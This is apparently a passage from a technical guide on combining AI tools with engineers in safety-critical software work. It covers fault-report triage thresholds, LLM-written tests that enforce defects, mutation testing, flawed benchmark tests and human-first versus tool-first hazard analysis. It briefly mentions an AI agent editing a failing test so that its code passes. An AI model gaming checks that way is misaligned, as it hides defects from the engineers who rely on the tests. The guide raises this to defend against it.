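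That is probably far better than the older methods, but the figure comes from Schlathölter's summary and is the share of verdicts that were correct, which is a weak measure when links are rare, just as it is for rare defects. In Kong's web-archiving collection, a tool that rejected all 1,602 pairs would be right 96.6% of the time. A team that wants to use such a method should ask for its recall and precision, and try it on links its own engineers have already settled. Schlathölter also points out that people still have to confirm the links these methods suggest, and that the methods cannot guarantee a complete list.

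Schlathölter proposes a way to prevent links from breaking. A program generates a small piece of code for each requirement, and developers refer to it in the related code and tests. When someone withdraws the requirement, every reference first produces a warning, and later the software fails to build. Schlathölter illustrates this with an example but does not report a trial. The build can confirm that a test mentions the dry-running requirement, but somebody still has to judge whether the test really checks it.

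### Sorting fault reports to an owner

A tool that sorts fault reports learns from old reports with known owners. It uses patterns in their wording and in other recorded details, such as the software version, to estimate the probability that each engineer is the right owner of a new report. For a complaint about a pump that stops during start-up, it might give 93% to the engineer for flow monitoring, 4% to the one for motor control and 3% to the one for the display. If the highest probability is above the confidence threshold, the tool assigns the report to that engineer.

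Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telephone networks, has used this method. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a study of it. Researchers developed a prototype between 2011 and 2016, the company turned it into an internal product in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the tool first assigned a report without human intervention.

Borg and colleagues later published the results under the same title. They report that the tool assigns 30% of incoming fault reports by itself and is right 75% of the time. Out of 1,000 reports, it therefore sends 225 to the right place and 75 to the wrong one, and leaves 700 to people. Ericsson resolved the automatically assigned reports about 21% faster, and the tool saved its most experienced engineers many hours.

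The 21% may partly reflect which reports the tool handles, because reports on which it has high confidence may also be easier to solve. Borg and colleagues used a statistical method called causal analysis to separate the tool's effect from other differences between the reports, but it can only account for recorded differences.

The tool did not benefit everyone at Ericsson equally. Fault reports used to go first to the teams responsible for the upper layers of the software, which began the search for the cause before passing reports down. The tool sent some reports straight to the lower layers, whose engineers then received them without that initial analysis. Filing had included some analysis that was easy to overlook, so a team that hands filing to a tool should check whether whoever currently does the filing also does other work, such as phoning the customer.

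Borg and colleagues contrast Ericsson with a large Turkish bank, where a tool has assigned all incoming reports, about 380 a day, to 65 teams since January 2018. The bank's staff considered the tool an improvement because it was quicker than people, though slightly less accurate. Wrong assignments were a bigger problem at Ericsson.

### When to file a report without review

How accurate the tool has to be depends on what a wrong assignment costs compared with filing by hand. Let p be the probability that the tool's choice is right, m the time it takes a person to file a report, and c the time lost when a report goes to the wrong engineer. Automatic filing costs (1 − p) × c on average. If people never make mistakes, filing by hand costs m. The tool is cheaper when

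(1 − p) × c < m, or p > 1 − m/c

If the pump team needs 10 minutes to file a report and loses 4 hours (240 minutes) over a misfiled one, the threshold is 1 − 10/240 = 95.8%.

People do make mistakes, however. If they misfile a share q of the reports, filing by hand costs m + q × c, and the condition becomes

p > 1 − q − m/c

If the team's engineers misfile 5% of reports, the threshold falls to 1 − 0.05 − 10/240 = 90.8%. At that threshold the tool misfiles 9.2% of reports, nearly twice as many as the engineers, but a report takes 22 minutes on average whether the tool or an engineer files it. The threshold is sensitive to the time lost to each misfiled report, as the table shows for the same 10 minutes of work.

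| Cost of a misfiled report | Threshold if people never misfile | Threshold if people misfile 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| 2 hours | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 4 hours | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| 8 hours | 97.9% | 92.9% |

If the pump team used a tool that was right 75% of the time, as at Ericsson, each report the tool filed would take 60 minutes on average, compared with 22 by hand. The same accuracy can save time in a company with thousands of engineers in several countries, because people there take longer to find the right team and are more likely to choose the wrong one.

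The threshold applies to each report separately, so the tool's average certainty can be above it while many reports fall below it. If the tool is 99% sure of half the reports and 83% sure of the other half, its average of 91% is just above the threshold. But each report in the less certain half takes up about 41 minutes on average if the tool files it, compared with 22 if an engineer does.

The formula counts only time. A report of a leak or an injury should go to a person at once, however sure the tool is, because nobody would accept a four-hour delay to save ten minutes.

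### Checking the stated probability

This assumes that the tool's stated probability is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the reports to which it gives 95% go to the right engineer. Machine-learning tools are not automatically calibrated. If a tool gives 95% to reports it gets right only 85% of the time, those reports will pass the threshold and the tool will lose money on them.

To check the tool, the pump team runs it on 1,000 past reports newer than the ones it learned from, and compares its choice of engineer with the one who eventually dealt with each fault. The team then groups the reports by the probability the tool gave.

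| Stated probability | Reports | Average stated probability | Correctly filed | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 400 | 98% | 376 | 94% |
| 91% to 95% | 200 | 93% | 170 | 85% |
| 80% to 91% | 200 | 86% | 150 | 75% |
| Below 80% | 200 | 60% | 106 | 53% |

The tool's stated probabilities are too high throughout. If the team believed them, it would let the tool file the reports in the top two rows. This would save 7.6 minutes a report in the top row, or about 51 hours in all. In the row below, each report would take 36 minutes instead of 22, which would lose about 47 hours and cancel nearly all of that saving. The team should go by the measured share and let the tool file only reports with a stated probability of 95% or more.

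Each group needs enough reports to distinguish overconfidence from chance. If the tool were right 93% of the time, it would file about 186 of 200 reports correctly, give or take four, so 170 is a clear sign of overconfidence. With only 20 reports, a well-calibrated tool could easily get 17 right by chance, which is also 85%. The team should also check each type of pump separately if it has enough reports, because a tool can be overconfident about one type and underconfident about another and still look well calibrated overall.

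Calibration does not last, because products change and engineers move to other work. According to Borg and colleagues, both the Turkish bank and Ericsson found that they had to monitor the tool's accuracy and show staff why it had chosen a particular team.

### What people keep

When an engineer wants to delete a link that the tool scores highly, or two engineers disagree about a link, someone who knows the requirement and someone who knows the test should decide together and record the reason. Otherwise the tool may propose the same link again and another engineer may accept it. This matters most when the link will later serve as proof that someone approved a change.

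People also handle new kinds of fault. A tool that learned from old reports can only choose among the owners in those reports. If the pump team starts using a new type of flow sensor, the tool may send every complaint about it to the engineer for the old type, with a high stated probability, because the complaints are worded the same way. The calibration table would not reveal this, as it contains no reports on the new sensor. An engineer should therefore assign all reports on a new part by hand for the first few months.

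Finally, an engineer checks a sample of the reports the tool has filed by itself. Suppose the pump team receives 100 fault reports a month and the tool files 40 of them. Checking ten of those 40 at random each month takes the team about 100 minutes. After six months, the 60 checked reports should include three or four misfiled ones if the tool is still right 94% of the time, and about nine if its accuracy has dropped to 85%.

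An engineer who receives somebody else's report will usually pass it on. But if the tool wrongly marks a new report as a repeat of a fault that the team has already corrected, nobody receives it, so waiting for complaints will not reveal the mistake. The engineer should therefore check every report that the tool closes as a repeat, and draw the random sample from the rest.

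## Writing and running tests

The tool runs the pump team's existing tests. Somebody first has to write each test by choosing a situation for the controller to handle, and somebody has to state the correct result. Language models now write thousands of tests, but stating the correct result is harder to automate, because a tool that has only the code can only describe what the code already does.

### Why the correct result cannot come from the code

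In software research, a test's oracle is the source of the correct result. According to Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, Barr and colleagues established in a 2015 survey that a complete oracle is impossible for most real software. Even a correct written specification of what the software should do cannot cover every input in every context.

The pump controller shows why the code alone is not enough to write a correct test. In the designer's first version, a pump started at 0 °C with an empty inlet ran for twelve seconds before the motor stopped, longer than the seal can withstand. A tool that read only that version could have written a test that expected the motor to stop after twelve seconds. The test would have passed until the designer corrected the limit to eight seconds, and then failed, wrongly indicating a fault in the corrected code.

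Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three open-source projects, and put small defects into the changed code. They kept only defects that the project's own tests missed and that some test could detect. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the defective code without seeing the correct version. The researchers ran each test on both versions. The percentages below are ranges across the three projects.

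| On the defective code | On the correct code | Effect of the test | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the defect | 2.4–4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the defect | 8.4–16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | Does not notice the defect | 41.4–69.5% |
| Fails | Fails | Wrong about both versions | 15.9–37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the defect reversed a check, so ordinary use of the software produced an error. The generated test passed only if that error occurred.

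The tests that revealed a defect would not have helped a real team, because generators of this kind normally discard any test that fails on the code they are working from. Charoosaei and colleagues kept these tests to count them. Between 83% and 91% of the tests that enforced a defect still did so at the end of the project history studied. The projects' own tests caught the defect at some later point in 36% of these cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. The defects were artificial, and the researchers simulated a developer who accepts every test unread, so a team that reads its tests should do better.

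An AI agent that writes the code and then its tests has the same problem. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models solve short programming tasks and kept the solutions with defects that were fairly hard to detect. Tests that a model wrote in the same session as the code detected about 14% of these defects, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a new session from the task description alone.

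Showing the model the code as well as the description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Prompts that made it reason step by step or check its own tests did not close the gap. Coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, is the usual measure of thoroughness, but it would not have revealed the problem because it was between 95% and 99% with or without the code. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the results the tests expect, although they did not measure this directly.

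A team can act on this with little effort by having the tool write tests from the requirement, in a new session without the code. Even so, tests written this way missed three quarters of the defects. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), tests written by language models caught at most about 30% of defects, even with explicit specifications and inputs that triggered the defects. Someone still has to check the tests' expected results.

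### Written scenarios compared with AI review

Another option is to have a second AI tool review the code. Zietsman compared this with written scenarios that software can run as tests. A scenario gives a starting situation, an action and the required result in nearly ordinary English. Each of his three experiments used five short functions (pieces of code that do one calculation), with one planted error per function. AI reviewers read every function five times without a specification.

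The first experiment used textbook errors, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Claude and the scenarios each found all of them every time. For the second experiment, Zietsman chose errors that count as errors only under the conventions of a particular field.

| Function | Planted error | Claude found it in |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance premium | Divides by 365 days even in a leap year | 5 of 5 runs |
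| Income tax | Applies one rate to everything instead of a rate for each band | 5 of 5 |
| Aircraft maintenance | Waits for both the hours limit and the cycles limit, instead of either | 5 of 5 |
| Share options | Uses the company's value after an investment instead of before | 4 of 5 |
| Interest rates | Estimates the rates between known ones on the wrong type of curve | 0 of 5 |

The scenarios caught all five. In its five reviews of the interest-rate function, Claude raised an unrelated point about sorting and said the code was correct. Zietsman thinks Claude did well on the first three because the code itself contained clues, such as the number 365.

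These results come from a second run. In the first, comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with the comments. Zietsman noticed this and replaced the comments with neutral ones for the second run.

The third experiment used four AI reviewers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and detection again ranged from 0% to 100%. All four missed a rule about medical diagnosis codes in all 20 reviews. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude presented the swapped figures as the official rule in all five runs, while Google's Gemini found the mistake every time.

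The samples are very small. A reviewer with a 50% chance of finding an error in each run would still find it in at least four of five runs about 19% of the time. Zietsman also designed the errors to test his own hypothesis, and whoever wrote the scenarios knew where the errors were, so a perfect score was almost certain. He discloses that Claude proposed the experimental design.

The flaw in the first run suggests that an AI reviewer can detect a broken convention if somebody has written it down. The experiments therefore support writing down the rules more strongly than they support using scenarios instead of AI review. The written rules must also be right, because if the pump team wrote twelve seconds into its specification, the tests would confirm the mistake.

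### Checking the tests with deliberate faults

Once a team has tests, it can check how sensitive they are with mutation testing. Software makes copies of the code, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The copies are called mutants. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the mutant, and if they all pass, there is a gap. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them and they do not count:

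mutation score = mutants caught / (all mutants − mutants that behave like the original)

Suppose the pump team had two tests of the corrected rule, and its reviewer asked for a third. In the first, the pump starts at 20 °C with an empty inlet, and the motor must stop after five seconds. In the second, the pump starts at 0 °C, the liquid takes seven seconds to flow fast enough, and the motor must keep running. In the reviewer's test, the pump starts at 0 °C with an empty inlet, and the motor must stop after eight seconds.

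| Mutant | Two original tests | With the reviewer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Never stops the motor | Caught | Caught |
| Normal limit of 6 seconds instead of 5 | Caught | Caught |
| Longer limit above 5 °C instead of below | Caught | Caught |
| Longer limit at start-up or in the cold, instead of only when both apply | Caught | Caught |
| Cold-start limit of 6 seconds instead of 8 | Caught | Caught |
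| Cold-start limit of 12 seconds instead of 8 | Missed | Caught |
| Longer limit whenever it is cold, even after start-up | Missed | Missed |
| Longer limit at exactly 5 °C as well as below | Missed | Missed |
| Changes a value that the program overwrites before using it | Does not count | Does not count |

The original tests score 5/8, or 62.5%, and the reviewer's test raises this to 6/8, or 75%. The two remaining mutants survive because there is no test in which the flow stops while a cold pump is already running, and no test at exactly 5 °C.

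The score does not show whether eight seconds is the right limit. If the code and the tests both used twelve, the tests could catch just as many mutants. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 language models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known defects. Coverage and mutation scores were useful for comparing the models when they worked from the corrected code. When they worked from the defective code, coverage was unreliable, and mutation testing did not apply because it starts with tests that pass and so excludes the ones that expose the defect.

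Meta has used language models to create both the mutants and the tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from a past privacy fault, writes similar faults into other code, and then writes a test to catch each one that the existing tests miss. Between October and December 2024 it went through 10,795 classes, or units of code, and produced 571 tests.

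Six engineers at WhatsApp and six at Messenger reviewed 191 of the tool's tests and accepted 73%. The acceptance rate was 90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp, a difference that Foster and colleagues think may reflect the culture of the two teams. Of the tests they rated, the engineers considered only 36% possibly or definitely related to privacy, but they often accepted the others for different reasons, such as covering an awkward special case.

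Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a team that judged tests by line coverage would have discarded almost half of them. The acceptance rate reflects only the engineers' opinion of the tests, not the number of defects caught. The tests had to pass on the current code, so they can protect against future mistakes but cannot reveal existing ones.

### When a failed test condemns correct work

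A test can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used to compare their models. In each problem, a model receives a description of a fault in an open-source program and has to correct it. The model passes if its version of the program passes all the tests, which are hidden from it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

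They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular way of correcting the fault. In one of these, the tests used a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the description, so a correct solution with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had corrected three.

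A strong model had struggled with these problems, so the rate is probably lower in the rest of the set. But the 82 alone make up 16% of all 500, even though three experts had checked each problem in 2024 to remove this kind of flaw. OpenAI sells models, so it benefits if faulty tests explain their failures. However, it later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, and withdrew the recommendation.

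OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in a coding benchmark are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. The two groups disagreed most about tests that were too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. AI agents can therefore help to find flawed tests, but on this evidence they are less likely than people to notice what a test leaves out.

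When a test fails, somebody has to decide whether the code or the test is at fault, and Meta's experience suggests that this need not take long. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that write tests to fail on a proposed change and pass on the version before it. Such a failure shows that the change altered the code's behaviour, but not whether the engineer meant it to. Automated checks removed the failures that were probably false alarms, which cut reviewing by about 70%. Meta then asked engineers about 41 failures. Eight were real defects, four of which would have caused serious failures in service.

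A precision of 20% was acceptable because engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. At five minutes each, dismissing all 33 false alarms took less than three hours, which is little work for preventing four serious failures. The balance would be worse if each dismissal required a phone call to a customer.

### One criterion for the pump controller

The pump team can have engineers write the acceptance criteria and take responsibility for them, while the tool turns each criterion into as many test cases as are useful, runs them and reports the failures. If somebody disputes a failure, an engineer decides whether to correct the code, the test or the criterion. An AI agent that wrote the code may not change or delete a test that the code fails, because the easiest way to make a test pass is to change what it expects.

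The acceptance criterion for dry running could read as follows:

> If the flow stays below 20 litres a minute while the motor is running, the controller stops the motor after 5 seconds. If the pump is starting up and the liquid was below 5 °C when the motor started, the limit is 8 seconds. Both limits have a tolerance of 0.2 seconds. Start-up ends when the flow first reaches 20 litres a minute. If there is no temperature reading, the limit is 5 seconds. If the flow recovers, the count starts again from zero. These limits are based on the seal, which can safely run dry for 10 seconds.

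The last sentence lets a later engineer check the limits against the data sheet and see what has to change if the team buys a different seal. An engineer can derive these tests from the criterion without looking at the code.

| State of the pump | Temperature | Flow | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 20 °C | None | Stops after 5 seconds |
| Starting | 0 °C | None | Stops after 8 seconds |
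| Starting | 0 °C | Enough after 7 seconds | Keeps running |
| Starting | 4.9 °C | None | Stops after 8 seconds |
| Starting | 5.0 °C | None | Stops after 5 seconds |
| Starting | No reading | None | Stops after 5 seconds |
| Already running | 0 °C | Stops | Stops after 5 seconds |
| Already running | 20 °C | Stops for 4 seconds, returns for 1, stops for 4 | Keeps running |

The fifth and seventh tests catch the two mutants that were left over, so the mutation score rises to 100%.

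The tool can now generate many more test cases. Combining every whole degree from −10 °C to 40 °C with two pump states and five flow rates (0, 10, 19, 20 and 30 litres a minute) gives 51 × 2 × 5 = 510 cases. The criterion determines the correct result for each. An engineer can check the totals instead of reading all 510 cases. The 8-second limit should apply at start-up for 15 temperatures and 3 flow rates, which makes 45 cases. The motor should keep running in 204 cases and stop after 5 seconds in the other 261. If the tool's list has 48 cases with the longer limit, it probably includes 5 °C by mistake.

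The tests also have to check the motor throughout. An industrial controller works in short cycles called scans, in which it reads the sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) proposes comparing the outputs with the requirements after every scan, because checks at selected scans can miss wrong outputs in between. If the pump's motor cut out for a moment after three seconds and restarted, a test that checked only the seventh second would pass.

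Suppose the last test in the table then fails. The motor stops one second into the second interruption because the code has been adding the two interruptions together. The code breaks the criterion, but the engineer who examines the failure wonders whether one second of liquid between the interruptions is enough to cool the seal. The data sheet does not cover this, so she phones the manufacturer and learns that the seal needs five seconds. She leaves the code unchanged, revises the criterion so that the count restarts only after five seconds of sufficient flow, and has the tool correct the expected result.

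## Choosing whether the tool or the engineer analyses first

A test covers only situations somebody has thought of. The pump team's first tests left out a cold start with an empty inlet, and only the tool's first analysis included it. If the tool had left it out too, a reviewer who started with the tool's list might not have looked any further. The team therefore has to decide whether the engineer or the tool lists hazards first, and whether the other sees that list before starting.

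### Four arrangements and their formulas

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) compares four ways to combine engineers with AI in safety analysis, the search for ways a product could hurt someone. The "shadow" is the set of hazards an engineer never considers because the tool's list has narrowed her thinking. For the pump's new start-up limit, the four arrangements would look like this.

- Tool first: the tool lists the hazards, and an engineer reviews the list and adds what is missing.
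- Working apart: the tool and one or more engineers each make a list without seeing the others, and a lead engineer merges them.
- Clerical tool: engineers do all the analysis, and the tool formats the tables and fills in the templates.
- Engineer first: an engineer makes her own list, then asks the tool what she has missed.

Each formula estimates the recall of the final list an arrangement produces. The engineer's recall when she works alone is h, and the tool's is a. Siddique's example sets h at 0.85 and a at 0.65.

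If the tool goes first, the engineer keeps everything it got right and looks for what it missed:

recall = a + (1 − a) × s × t × h

The factor s is the share of the engineer's ability to find hazards that remains after she reads the tool's list. Siddique calculates it by multiplying three effects. The list narrows the engineer's idea of what counts as a hazard, which leaves 80% of the possibilities open to her. Checking the list takes 70% of her effort, which leaves 30% for her own search. She also doubts findings that the tool does not share, and keeps only 70% of them. So s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. The factor t, which Siddique sets at 0.6, accounts for lost time, because managers who see a tool produce a list in minutes tend to shorten the schedule. The engineer would find 85% of hazards on her own, but after reading the list she finds 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 8.6% of those the tool missed.

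For the tool and k engineers working apart, the formula is

recall = 1 − r × b − (1 − r) × (1 − h)^k × (1 − a)

For a share r (0.3) of the hazards, the analysts tend to fail together, and the probability that they all miss such a hazard is b (0.4). Any other hazard stays off the list only if the tool and every engineer independently miss it. Siddique assumes three engineers.

With a clerical tool, the engineers' recall hardly changes:

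recall = h × (1 − e × d)

The danger is that a task that looked clerical involves real analysis. This happens with probability e = 0.03 and affects a share d = 0.5 of the hazards.

If the engineer goes first, the tool can only add to her list:

recall = h + (1 − h) × v × (1 − w) × a

The engineer accepts a share v (0.7) of the tool's correct suggestions. Because the tool is given her list, it loses a share w (0.3) of its ability to find anything new.

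| Arrangement | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | | 0.85 |
| Tool first | 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Working apart, three engineers | 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Clerical tool | 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) | 0.84 |
| Engineer first | 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 | 0.90 |

According to Siddique, the tool usually analyses first, because it seems to do most of the work and the engineer only has to check the results. In this example, that order finds 17 percentage points fewer of the hazards than the engineer finds alone. But Siddique chose the example's values as plausible illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering.

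### How well the formulas hold up

The paper also works out how good a tool must be before tool first does no harm, and here it contains an error. Setting the first formula equal to h gives

a ≥ h × (1 − s × t) / (1 − s × t × h) = 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914 = 0.84

The paper uses the same formula but gives the result as 0.74. A tool with a recall of 0.74 would bring the arrangement's recall to only 0.76. The corrected threshold is almost as high as the engineer's own recall because she adds so little in this arrangement.

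The tool contributes almost nothing to the 0.88 for working apart. By the same formula, three engineers without it would reach 0.878, so it adds less than 0.2 percentage points. For one engineer and the tool, the formula gives 0.84, which is lower than the 0.85 for the engineer alone. That cannot be right, because merging the tool's list with hers removes nothing she found. The error arises because the formula assumes she misses at least 40% of the hazards on which analysts fail together, so her own recall is at most 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.775, not 0.85. It is fairer to compare teams of equal size. With three reviewers, having the tool analyse first gives 0.73, so working apart still looks much better.

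The comparison with engineer first is less certain. Siddique's description of that arrangement allows for time lost while the engineer makes her list, but the formula leaves it out, so only the tool-first formula counts the loss from a shorter schedule. The formulas also assume that the engineer keeps all of the tool's correct findings if she reads them before making her own list, but only 70% if she reads them afterwards. The table shows how changing these assumptions affects the results.

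| Assumptions | Tool first | Engineer first |
|---|---|---|
| Siddique's values | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| No lost time in either arrangement | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 40% of the engineer's time lost in both | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Pump team's recall (tool 0.9, engineer 0.8), other values as in the first row | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| As above, but the engineer accepts every correct suggestion | 0.91 | 0.93 |

With Siddique's values, engineer first beats tool first only if the engineer keeps at least about 63% of her usual time, and it beats working alone only if she keeps at least about 92%. A manager who adopts engineer first and then cuts the schedule by 40% loses the whole benefit. The last two rows show that a tool better than the engineer can reverse the ranking, and that a small change in her willingness to accept its suggestions can restore it.

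The formulas also count only missed defects. A merged list contains all the false alarms as well as all the real findings. If three engineers and the tool each reported six different false alarms a month, with no overlap between them, the lead engineer would have to dismiss 24 false alarms to keep at most ten real defects. Precision would be about 29% even if the list missed nothing.

The formulas show which quantities matter, but a team can't rely on them for the ranking. In every row of the table, though, recall when the tool goes first stays within five points of the tool's own recall. That prediction can be compared with experiments.

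### What happened when reviewers started from the tool's list

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recorded over 50 hours of code review by 29 developers, who had 11 years of programming experience on average. The developers reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 errors. Some reviews started from nothing and some from a review that GPT-4 had written. Others started from a review that listed every planted error and that the researchers presented as the tool's work. Each condition produced 24 reviews.

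| | No tool | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted errors reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually all |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had reported and mostly commented on the places it had flagged. They reported more issues than reviewers without a tool, but the extra ones were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted errors averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4's additional findings. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance.

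These results give a rough estimate of s, the share of a reviewer's ability that remains after reading the tool's list. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted errors on average, and reviewers who started from them ended with 50%, so they found about 8 of the remaining 58 percentage points, or 14%. Reviewers without a tool found 50% of all the planted errors, which puts s at about 14/50, or 0.28. The loss is large, though smaller than Siddique's 0.168 implies. If reading the list had not reduced the reviewers' ability, they would have reached about 71%. The estimate mixes an average with medians, and the errors that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people, in which case the true loss is smaller.

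GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, and a newer one would presumably have listed more of the planted errors. Its reviewers might then have done about as well as those given the complete review, who reported nearly everything but still needed time to understand each comment and check it in the code. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a benchmark of AI agents for code review, still cites the experiment's findings as a warning against trusting automated reviews too much. Tufano and colleagues warn that 29 people may be too few to detect some effects.

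Other evidence on time is mixed. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) describes another team's experiment with more than 200 engineers, in which an AI assistant shortened reviews by 23%. Meta ran a randomised trial, reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), in which reviewers saw corrections that AI had written in response to their comments. These reviewers spent 5.5% longer on each change because they felt responsible for checking the corrections too. The slowdown disappeared once Meta hid the corrections unless reviewers clicked to see them. The time a tool saves seems to depend partly on how much it gives the reviewer to read.

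Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the tool's review only after the reviewer has finished, as do Crupi and colleagues. The advice is sensible, although the experiment did not test that order. It also goes against what many developers want. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten people at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that summarised each change and pointed out concerns at the start, and another that only answered questions. Most preferred the first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. The study did not count defects, so the order developers prefer may not be the one that finds the most errors.

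### A court task where starting from the tool's answers worked

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) had a better result in a study of lawsuits over unpaid debts, conducted with the Superior Court of Los Angeles. If the person being sued never responds, the court can rule for the company that sued without a trial. Court staff first have to check that the company's documents meet the legal requirements, and they have about four minutes for each case. In a sample of 188 cases that the court had approved, 4% had defects that should have prevented the ruling.

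The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and assigned them at random to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and judged seven requirements in each, such as whether the company had sued within four years of the last payment. The assistant marked each requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the passages that supported its answer, with a link to the page. The assistant used GPT-4.1, and its software discarded any quotation it could not find in the original file.

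Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% without it, and were 26% faster. They did at least as well as the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the differences were small enough to be chance. This is a better result than in the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, where people working with an AI tended to do worse than the AI alone when it was better than they were.

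The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results.

| | Code review | Court cases |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers looked for | Anything wrong with the program | Seven set requirements |
| What supported the tool's findings | A written comment about the code | A quotation highlighted in the case file |
| Tool compared with people | Listed 42% of planted errors; people found 50% | More accurate than people on all seven requirements |
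| Reviewers | Experienced developers | Newly trained law students |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 |

The fixed list of requirements can't explain the gain by itself, because students without the assistant worked through the same list, but it may explain why there was no harm. A reviewer who has to answer seven questions must look at all seven, whatever the tool has pointed to, though the tool's answers can still bias a verdict. In the code review, reviewers had no list except GPT-4's comments.

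The quotations probably explain much of the gain. The assistant helped most with the three requirements for which students had to search many pages for a specific fact, such as the date of the last payment. Errors on these fell by 47% to 62%, and time by 30% to 34%. Proving who had owned the debt takes more reasoning, and the time saved there was 18%, which could be due to chance. A quotation lets the reader check a fact without a long search, but helps less with a judgement that depends on several documents.

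Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, a benefit that Siddique's formulas cannot show. When students rejected a case over the last payment date, they were right 57% of the time with the assistant and 41% without it. The evidence on misses is weaker because serious defects were rare. Students with the assistant rejected 9 of the 11 cases that the court should have thrown out, compared with 8 without it. They also had a limit of ten minutes a case, after which the software marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied, so slower reviewers would have missed some defects.

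Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, and both compared running the tool first only with using no tool. Together they suggest that running the tool first is reasonable when somebody has fixed the questions in advance and each answer comes with evidence a reviewer can open. They do not show that it works better than having the engineer analyse first, even under those conditions.

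### How the tool behaves when it goes second

Going second puts the tool at a disadvantage, which Siddique's w represents, and medical researchers have measured something close to it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to language models in 21 configurations. Each model suggested diagnoses alone, then again after seeing a clinician's list and being told to do its own analysis. The proportion of answers with at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 66% to 94%.

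In another condition, the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, much as an engineer's list might leave out a hazard. The models then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 without extra reasoning scored 75.5% alone and lost 10.4 points, so its w was about 10.4 / 75.5 = 0.14, less than half of Siddique's 0.3. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned for longer lost 1.7 to 4.4 points.

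These exchanges were simulated and each had one correct diagnosis, whereas a pump can have many hazards at once. Still, they suggest that the engineer's list restricts a good tool only a little. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling the model the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading lists. The pump team can likewise describe the engineer's list to the tool as incomplete. It can also run the tool once without her list and once with it, which takes only computing time.

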